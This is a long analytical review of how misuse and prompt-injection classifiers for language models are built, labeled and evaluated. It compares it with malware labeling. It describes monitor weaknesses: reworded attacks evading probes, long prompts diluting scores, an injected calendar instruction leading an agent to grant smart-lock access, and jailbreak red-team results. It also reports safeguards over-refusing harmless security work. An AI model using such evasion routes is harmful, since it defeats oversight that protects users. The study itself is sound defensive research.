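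Security experts collected and labelled both the short attacks and the short hard negatives, such as requests to review code for weaknesses, which guards against a classifier using the prompt's source as a shortcut. The design the researchers chose for further study missed 8.6% of the short attacks and flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives, so it must have learned more than who selected the prompt. But it flagged only 0.7% of ordinary prompts, so the short hard negatives were nearly ten times as likely to cause a false alarm.

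The researchers also found a serious leak. They had made 2,147 long attacks by embedding short requests in large amounts of code, and 1,711 of them contained a request that was also in the training data. They removed all 1,711. An overlap check on whole prompts could easily have missed the leak, because the copied request is a tiny fraction of a prompt that contains several code repositories.

To choose a threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation datasets:

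$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The reasoning is that attacks are very rare and that flagging an occasional security question is acceptable.

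These weights are a policy choice, and they strongly affect the results. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the classifiers were missing too many. With the original weights, the chosen design missed 16.7% of short attacks and flagged 2.0% of short hard negatives. Changing the objective after seeing results is a mild form of biased parameter selection, but they disclosed the change and published both sets of results.

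### Averages and maximums on long prompts

The largest failure came from prompt length. The probes were trained on short prompts, but the long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The table compares six designs.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
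| Attention (weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single-token scores | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window (chosen design) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In a simplified version with one set of weights, its score is

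$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

where $v_j$ is the evidence of an attack at token $j$ and $e^{a_j}$ is that token's weight. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens and each gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt with 100 other tokens, the request has 10,000 of the 10,100 units of weight, or 99%. In a prompt with 900,000 other tokens, it has 10,000 of 910,000, or about 1%. The request is the same, but the harmless text now determines nearly all of the score.

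The chosen design calculates the same weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j} v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}$$

Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute the score, but every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt with 200 windows would almost never cause a false alarm, while one with 900,000 would do so about 9% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this risk by smoothing out isolated high scores. Designs that rely on single tokens lack this protection, and one of them flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

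*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, had proposed the moving average to solve the same dilution problem. In Google DeepMind's test, it caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which a developer who measured only missed attacks would not have noticed.

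Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. An ordinary test without long prompts would not have revealed the failure. On 12 public datasets whose training and test data were alike, the plain attention probe was among the best designs, with a median AUC of 0.98. The intrusion detectors showed the same pattern, with two models scoring equally on familiar data but differing greatly on unfamiliar data.

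The exact figures warrant some caution. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the chosen design would have missed seven. The long prompts were synthetic, and real long documents may cause different errors. The researchers trained every design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. Another version often did much better on the test, so validation scores did not reliably identify the best version.

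One of the competing designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. It generated about 2,500 probe designs and ranked them partly by their performance on long prompts, which the main study otherwise reserved for the final test. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but doubt it mattered much, since the design also did well on other data and another model.

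### Combining a probe with a prompted classifier

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, made different errors from the chosen probe.

| Test data | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
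| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These differences are the reason to combine the two in a cascade, which sends Flash only the prompts with an uncertain probe score. Error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. Sending more raised the error because the probe was right in some cases where Flash was wrong. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

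The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers drew the cost curves by sweeping thresholds on the test data. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the probe's 0.7% false-positive rate would produce about 77 false alarms for every attack it caught, so the probe alone would be a poor basis for banning accounts.

The most worrying result is that the chosen probe missed 42.5% of reworded attacks, compared with 8.6% of short attacks in their original wording. Another Gemini model had reworded each request once, and an automated judge had confirmed that the answers were still harmful. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little against people who adapt to the classifier. They report no error rates from the probes now in use.

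### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model without safety training generates requests and answers for each permitted and restricted category. Other steps paraphrase, translate or disguise these texts. The classifiers learn from the results and from harmless examples that contractors supplied. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

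This method avoids part of the source-identity problem because the same process generates harmful and harmless texts on related subjects. The permitted categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, so many harmless examples should work as hard negatives. The contractors' pool could still introduce a shortcut because all of it is harmless. The paper doesn't report a test on a source left entirely out of training.

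The false-positive rate depended heavily on the classifier's version and rules. A prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

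Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). To win the top reward of $15,000, a participant had to find a single approach that drew answers to all ten restricted questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports achieved this. Since the prototype refused almost half of ordinary traffic, the result is only weak evidence of how well a usable classifier would resist attack.

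One report from the exercise seemed to show a completely successful attack, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm. A product can therefore leak harmful text even when its classifier works correctly. Many other high-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the automated grading and were less useful to an attacker than their scores implied, so the grading probably overstated some of the classifiers' failures.

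The improved chemical-weapons version had only an automated test, and no person had tried to break it. The system with classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The 95% may be slightly optimistic because Anthropic had chosen the thresholds to maximise detection on its jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms.

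### The two-stage successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input check with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. In the final two-stage system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the conversation and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides based on a weighted average of both scores.

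Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 without acting on its decisions (a shadow deployment). The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight restricted questions.

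| System | Relative cost | Attempts by testers | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a combined score | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

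The reduction in computation is large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the oldest design's rate, testers would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the reward programme did find such attacks on the earlier two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

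The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Two of the other designs in the table refused less traffic than the final system.

They compared probes with other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attempts had never entered the training data. Splitting the data by attacker in this way avoids a common leak. However, they used the same test set to tune the weights for combining scores. Equal weights worked almost as well, so the tuning probably made little difference.

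On these attacks, the scores of two language-model classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's. That helps explain why combining a probe with a language model worked so well. For a provider's workload, however, agreement on harmless lookalikes matters more. The paper doesn't report that agreement, but it notes that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

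Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage system could slightly outperform its stronger classifier alone, because the weaker one screened out some false alarms. They warn that this advantage may not hold against an attacker who learns to get past the first stage, since the stronger classifier then never receives the prompt. Their study could not test for this because it used attacks collected against other systems.

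### Detectors on the market and general models

Very few independent studies cover commercial detectors. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built the BELLS benchmark, which has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They compared five commercial detectors with general language models given a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Avoiding false alarms counts for half of the score, and each of the two kinds of detection counts for a quarter.

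| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
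| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The main table in the paper appears to have the headings of its two detection columns reversed. The results by type of harm match the order used here.)

All six general models scored higher than all five detectors. The "bitter lesson" of the title is that general ability matters more than specialised training. NeMo, the best of the detectors, is a prompted classifier that used the older model GPT-3.5. Its prompt was more elaborate than the one-line question given to the newer models, but it still scored lower.

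LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were built to detect jailbreaks and injections. This partly explains why they caught many jailbreaks but almost no direct requests for the same harmful content, a result that looks strikingly like shortcut learning. A provider may even want to flag a harmless question in a jailbreak template, since few ordinary users write that way. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to handle every kind of misuse. Their benchmark shows that these detectors can't do that alone, but it doesn't show that they fail to detect jailbreaks and injections.

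The kinds of jailbreak that these two detectors caught are better evidence of a shortcut. The detectors did well on some sophisticated attacks but failed on simple changes to how the text was written. A detector that had learned the wording of familiar templates would fail in this way, but one that recognised the purpose of a jailbreak probably would not.

Several choices may have favoured the general models. GPT-4 provided the first labels, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts. Many of the harmless prompts were easy, such as one asking whether the model prefers to watch films at home. Even so, GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of them, which would mean 150,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless messages. The tests date from January and February 2025, and every model tested is now several generations old.

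Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. Sharma, Tong and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one given only instructions, one that reasoned before answering and one given 32 examples. Although the trained classifiers were built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, they blocked more jailbreaks and caused fewer extra refusals. They also cost less to run.

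Differences in the models and tests can explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Anthropic trained capable language models on a large dataset made for its own rules, then tested them under those rules. BELLS tested detectors on 11 kinds of harm, and some of those detectors are small models built for a narrow purpose. Training seems to help when the underlying model is capable and the training data match the task. A general model has the advantage when the range of misuse is broad or unpredictable.

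### Do prompted classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A prompted classifier isn't trained on a misuse dataset, so it can't learn that emails are harmless from a dataset in which every email happened to be. It may still react to a topic or a format instead of to harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't trained for Google DeepMind's task, flagged 14.1% of short hard negatives compared with 0.3% of ordinary prompts. The difference was smaller for the trained probe.

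The instructions can also change the result greatly. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions for detecting hidden injections in 10,054 prompts.

| Instructions | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mention of hidden injections | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

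The analyst version had a high detection rate, but it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, the injection benchmark. Because it flagged almost everything in this material, its detection rate is little evidence that it could recognise an injection. A developer who tested only on attacks would have missed these false positives and chosen this version.

Mentioning hidden injections in the prompt for Fomin's model doubled detection and reduced false alarms, so the basic question had apparently not made the task clear. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original instructions for Gemini, some written to correct known mistakes, but none reduced both misses and false alarms. A capable model with clear instructions may gain little from rewording, whereas Fomin's small model may have needed more guidance.

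Judges of model responses have a similar weakness. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the judge's instructions and found that wording alone changed the measured share of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. This is also a problem for research on misuse classifiers, because many studies use such judges to decide whether an attack succeeded.

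A prompted classifier may also fail to follow the operator's definition of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests LLM judges with no definition of safety, altered definitions, and an absurd one about ball sports. Its subtitle refers to the judges' "rigid priors", or fixed assumptions about what is unsafe. A classifier with such assumptions could keep flagging routine security questions however carefully the provider wrote rules permitting them.

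Prompted classifiers avoid shortcuts that come from a task-specific training set, but like trained detectors, they can be sensitive to topic and format. Developers can still tune them on the test set by revising the instructions until the score improves.

### Complaints and restricted access

Complaints from users can reveal false alarms that a benchmark misses. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, security researchers objected that its safeguards blocked harmless work such as code analysis. The French report *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* describes the filters as keyword-based. Keyword filtering would fit the trigger-word results, but a blocked request alone can't prove it, since a classifier could also block a request because of its overall subject.

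Poireault (2026) reported in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone with added safeguards and Mythos 5 with restricted access. Checking who is asking might distinguish a defender from an attacker when their prompts are identical. However, it would help only the users who pass the check, and someone could misuse or steal an approved account.

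Companies also publish figures for particular fixes. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic designed the classifier with that technique in mind, so the figure resembles recall on attacks from the training data. It shows that the fix worked, but it doesn't estimate how many new techniques the classifier would catch.

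### What outsiders cannot check

None of these company reports can show how much real misuse the classifiers miss. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of traffic, but this figure puts no limit on missed attacks. Because misuse is so rare, a classifier that caught half of it could flag almost the same share of traffic as one that caught nearly all of it. Paid testers provide separate evidence about misses, but they work on a few set questions for a limited time.

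The data are also private. Kramár and colleagues used internal traffic and attacks, while Sharma, Tong and colleagues withheld some details of their method for security reasons. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a published training set would help attackers and could expose users. But it prevents outsiders from searching the training data for copied test items or retraining the classifiers with one source left out.

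Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank the UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system, but report no separate results from those tests. Mariaccia and colleagues could not include Anthropic's classifiers in BELLS because they had no access to them. Google DeepMind repeated its comparison of probe designs on the open model Gemma 2, using public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news. Other researchers could check that comparison, but not the error rates for cyberattacks.

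The companies published some unflattering results, including the prototype that refused 44% of traffic and the probe that missed 42.5% of rewritten attacks. This makes selective reporting less of a concern, but the results still need replication. An outside evaluator could run some tests without the training data. If allowed to submit secret prompts and see the classifier's scores, the evaluator could change one word or format at a time and measure false alarms on new hard negatives. Finding the cause of any failure would still require the training data.

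## How misuse labels are made, and how this differs from malware

Even an evaluator with full access to a company's training data would have to decide whether to trust the labels. Malware researchers have the same problem, because they rarely know for certain which files are malicious. However, a suspicious file doesn't change, so they can run it, scan it again a year later and send it to colleagues. A message to a chatbot can be misuse or honest work depending on who sent it and why, and the provider may never learn either.

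| Step | Malware file | Message to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Users submit suspicious files to a scanning service | A classifier flags a message, or someone reports an account |
| First label | Dozens of antivirus engines vote | A language model or a reviewer applies the provider's policy |
| Check | An analyst runs the file on an isolated machine | A reviewer reads the conversation and infers the intent |
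| Later correction | Anyone can rescan the file after the engines improve | Someone has to find new evidence about the user or the outcome |
| Sharing | Researchers exchange the file itself | Privacy limits what the provider can release |

### Antivirus votes

Malware labels commonly come from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than 70 antivirus engines. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used it. Of the 93 that explained how they turned the engines' results into a label, 50 labeled a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it. All but 11 of the 115 papers relied on a single scan of each file.

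Zhu and colleagues tested these habits by having 65 engines rescan 14,423 new files every day for 13 months. The table shows how often a file's label changed under different rules.

| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Always malicious | Always harmless | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 9.4% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 48.4% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 16.4% | 53.3% | 30.2% |

Labels on ordinary files would probably change less, because the researchers chose the files so that about half had a malicious verdict on the first day. Requiring a second engine to agree removed most of the instability, but a stable label can still be wrong. Some groups of engines gave nearly identical verdicts, so several matching votes may be no stronger evidence than one. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android samples, notes that requiring more engines to flag a file makes a label more trustworthy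 but misses more malware. *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds fluctuated within four months, and notes that VirusTotal rescans a file only when a user asks.

The engines can also be wrong together. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took the family names of 8,172 malicious Android apps from experts' technical reports, then ran two tools that combine antivirus verdicts into a family name. For 25% of the apps that both tools could name, the tools agreed with each other but not with the experts. Classifiers trained on expert labels were over 96% accurate, while those trained on antivirus labels were about 60% accurate when tested against the experts' names. These errors are in identifying an app's family, which is harder than deciding whether the app is malicious.

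Bai and colleagues could find the errors because the apps still existed, and they could release the apps for others to check. About 28% of the apps appeared in an expert report more than a year after their first submission to VirusTotal. Researchers can therefore correct a label long after collecting the file, although the delay doesn't prove that nobody had detected the apps earlier.

### Judging a message

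Rescanning can't reveal what a user meant, and the right label also depends on the policy in force. For example, when Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, many questions went from restricted to permitted even though the wording of the questions hadn't changed.

A misuse label can also depend on what happens after the user's request. In one conversation from the GuardZoo benchmark, a user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent tries to carry it out. The benchmark labels the exchange unsafe in three categories, although the user's request was harmless.

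In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo by relabelling 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, including Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails. Three language models from different companies judged whether each item was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it violated. The models agreed completely on 20,133 items (62%), and human annotators decided the other 12,327.

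The models probably disagreed about safety itself on fewer than 38% of items. An item that all three called unsafe still counted as disputed if they chose different categories, and 35% of the unsafe items ended up with more than one category. The 62% of items on which the models agreed may include shared mistakes, because Mo and colleagues accepted unanimous labels without sending them to the annotators. The malware tools made this kind of mistake. Using models from three companies should make such mistakes less likely, though the models may have learned similar habits from similar text.

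GuardZoo also helps to test whether inconsistent labels explain why classifiers do badly on unfamiliar datasets. Mo and colleagues relabelled all nine sources to the same standard, then fine-tuned four guard models on seven of them and tested the models on the other two. Accuracy fell from 88–89% on the familiar sources to 81–85% on the held-out ones, and F1 fell from about 0.91 to between 0.37 and 0.66. Much of the drop in F1 may be because unsafe items were rarer in the held-out sources. The results imply that they made up at most a quarter of those sources, compared with half of the whole benchmark. But the fall in accuracy suggests that consistent labels don't remove the gap.

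### Few confirmed cases, clustered by operator

Providers have their strongest evidence of misuse when they investigate a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes banned accounts from a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

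A request to turn notes into a progress report looks harmless. If a developer labels every message from these accounts as misuse, including requests like this, a classifier trained on single prompts may learn the operators' topics and writing habits, which help it recognise the same operators but not others.

Such bans also provide fewer independent examples than the number of messages suggests. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, describes accounts that OpenAI banned in August for promoting pro-Russian narratives with a fake "sovereignty" index. A dataset drawn from the August and October bans could contain thousands of messages from a handful of campaigns. If $n$ messages come in equal groups of $m$, and the results for messages in a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent messages is

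$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For example, suppose five operators each sent 200 messages and $\rho$ is 0.5. The effective number is about 10, so the 1,000 messages estimate recall about as precisely as 10 unrelated messages would.

Malware has the same problem to a lesser degree. One family accounts for 14% of the apps in AndroTruth, and ten families account for 52%. However, the dataset has 187 families, so a researcher can put each family entirely in either the training set or the test set and still have many families in both sets.

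Counts of banned accounts are much larger, but a ban does not confirm misuse, since Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as an unsupported location. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, alongside the 1.45 million bans mentioned earlier. The page links to only three public reports on threats the company has investigated, though Anthropic may have confirmed many more cases without publishing them.

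Uploaded files are an exception. To find images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic uses hash matching, which recognises copies of known files much as antivirus software does. There is no equivalent for most conversations, and a provider that shared its conversations could expose its users and give others a collection of harmful requests.

### How attackers shape the examples

Contests and paid testing produce many more labelled attacks. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues ran the contest mentioned earlier (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025), in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. In most levels, they had to make the assistant send a specified word to a specified address. The organisers explained how the defences worked, told participants which steps of each attempt had succeeded and did not penalise failures.

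Hashmi and colleagues calculated how far the entries got in each of the two phases.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Got past the defence | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Made the assistant use its email tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

Full success required the email to reach the assistant, get past the defence and trigger the right message to the right address. Only about 3,000 entries fully succeeded in Phase 1 and 300 in Phase 2. Labelling every entry an attack would therefore produce a very different positive class from labelling only full successes.

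The attacks also depend on the system they target. Between the phases, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier entries. They later tested several detectors on the entries from each phase that had triggered the email tool.

| Detector | Phase 1 attacks caught | Phase 2 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
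| Probe on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Prompted classifier | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The Phase 2 attacks were harder for the text classifiers to detect but easier for the probe. The probe's lead in recall over the original text classifier grew from 16 points in Phase 1 to 47 in Phase 2. Phase 2 also used fewer kinds of email scenario, so the new defences may not be the only cause. Either way, these recall figures depend on both the detector and the particular group of attackers.

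Whether an email is a successful attack also depends on the monitored model. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on newer models, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5.

Contest rules create patterns in the data. Most winning entries had to produce the same word and address, so a detector could learn to recognise these. The contest also attracted almost no harmless emails, and Hashmi and colleagues had only 203 for the harmless side of their test data. A word-frequency classifier they trained on the contest data had an AUC of 0.572 on BIPIA, barely better than guessing.

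With free retries, participants could also submit many versions of one idea. The 461,640 entries contained 208,095 distinct prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data by team and phase to reduce near-copies across training and test data. Hashmi and colleagues show how much the split affects predictions of what an entry will achieve.

| Outcome to predict | F1, random split | F1, trained on Phase 1 and tested on Phase 2 |
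|---|---|---|
| Gets past the defence | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| Triggers the email tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| Full success | 0.167 | 0.000 |

Near-copies probably inflated the random-split scores, but the labels also changed meaning between phases. The organisers strengthened the defences, so an email that would have got past them in Phase 1 could fail in Phase 2. The classifier might have learned the old defences well and still mispredicted results against the new ones.

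Static tests also overstate robustness to adaptive attackers. A model trained to resist injections failed against fewer than 5% of attacks in older benchmarks but 32% of those from the contest.

Attacks that evade detection are the hardest to collect. The contest organisers recorded every entry, so they know that about 24,400 Phase 1 entries triggered the right message to the right address, and that the defences detected about 21,400 of these. A provider that saved only detected attacks would have most of the working ones but none of the roughly 3,000 that evaded detection. Contestants submit their successful attacks to win a prize, whereas real attackers have good reason to hide theirs.

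### Why reviewing flags hides missed misuse

The same selection affects everyday monitoring. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways of finding violations: the company's own detection systems and user reports. Someone who misuses a model is unlikely to report it, so a request that the detection systems miss often receives no label.

Suppose a provider receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

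| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 998,400 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers read all 1,600 flagged messages, confirm 600 as harmful and reject 1,000, which gives a precision of 37.5%. The classifier flagged every harmful message they know of, so a developer who treats the reviewed messages as the whole test set would report a recall of 100%, when the true figure is 60%.

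If the provider retrains on these labels and treats every unflagged message as harmless, the training data will include 400 harmful messages labeled harmless. The new classifier then learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages can correct the estimate. In 10,000 of them, reviewers would find about four harmful ones. If they find $k$, the estimated recall is

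$$\frac{600}{600 + 998{,}400 \times k/10{,}000}$$

With $k = 4$, this is 60%. But four is a small count, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 10.2.

| Value used for $k$ | Estimated number of missed messages | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lower limit) | 109 | 85% |
| 4 (count in the sample) | 399 | 60% |
| 10.2 (upper limit) | 1,022 | 37% |

Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 37% to 85%. At two minutes per message, the audit would take 333 hours. An audit ten times as large would probably find about 40 misses and narrow the range to 52–68%, but it would take over 3,300 hours, and reviewers would have to read 100,000 unflagged private messages.

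Reviewer errors can matter more than the sample size. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless message in 1,000 harmful, the audit of 10,000 messages produces about ten false cases on top of the four real ones, and estimated recall falls to about 30%. The disputes over GuardZoo suggest that an error rate this low would be hard to achieve, though ordinary traffic contains many more obviously harmless messages than GuardZoo does.

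### Does malware really differ?

Malware authors also try to avoid detection, and disguising a program can be easy. Zhu and colleagues used two commercial tools to turn four ransomware programs into 120 new files, then confirmed in a virtual machine that each file still carried out its malicious actions. Some antivirus engines also flagged harmless programs disguised with the same tools, so they seem to have reacted to the disguise, much as a jailbreak detector may react to a template.

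Misuse requests differ from malware mainly in how researchers can test a disguised attack. Rewritten malware must still run, and an analyst can check whether it does. People can word a request for dangerous information more freely, and a single rewording got many more attacks past Google DeepMind's probe. The answer must still be useful to the attacker, but a person or another model has to judge whether it is.

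Prompt injections fall between malware and harmful requests because the injected instruction has to make the model act. In Phase 1 of the email contest, 19% of the entries that a defence detected also triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and making an attack work. The trade-off may be smaller than these figures suggest, since many undetected entries could have been weak attempts with little to detect. A researcher can still replay an injection and check whether the model takes the forbidden action, much as an analyst can run a suspicious program.

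Malware labels require judgement too. Bai and colleagues excluded one app because two companies had given it different family names and described different behaviour, and the researchers could not establish which company was right. Support technicians and intruders can use the same remote-control software, so running it doesn't always show whether it is malicious.

The strength of the analogy therefore depends on the kind of misuse. It is strong for injections, whose effects researchers can reproduce. Researchers can also replay a jailbreak, but they have to decide whether the answer is harmful. The analogy is weakest for ordinary security questions, where even a complete record of the prompt and the answer may not reveal the user's intent.

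### When the monitored model changes

An antivirus update can change the verdict on a file without changing the file. A probe, however, takes the monitored model's activations as input. When that model is updated, the same prompt produces different activations, which the probe's old weights may no longer classify correctly.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, then added artificial changes to the embeddings without retraining the classifier. AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a provider that monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

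The simulation probably exaggerates the danger of an ordinary update. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently, and they do not know how large the changes are in practice. They describe the damaging change as a turn of about one degree. However, their formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding. The typical length of that noise is

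$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$$

compared with 1 for the embedding itself. That would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse after adding the same small vector to every embedding, which should move all scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how small a change can break a probe.

Tests on real updates give more moderate results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated two open models and left the probes unchanged. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, with a median loss of about 0.04 to 0.06. Probes for private information were affected most, and probes for harmful requests lost at least 0.05 in 36% of all cases.

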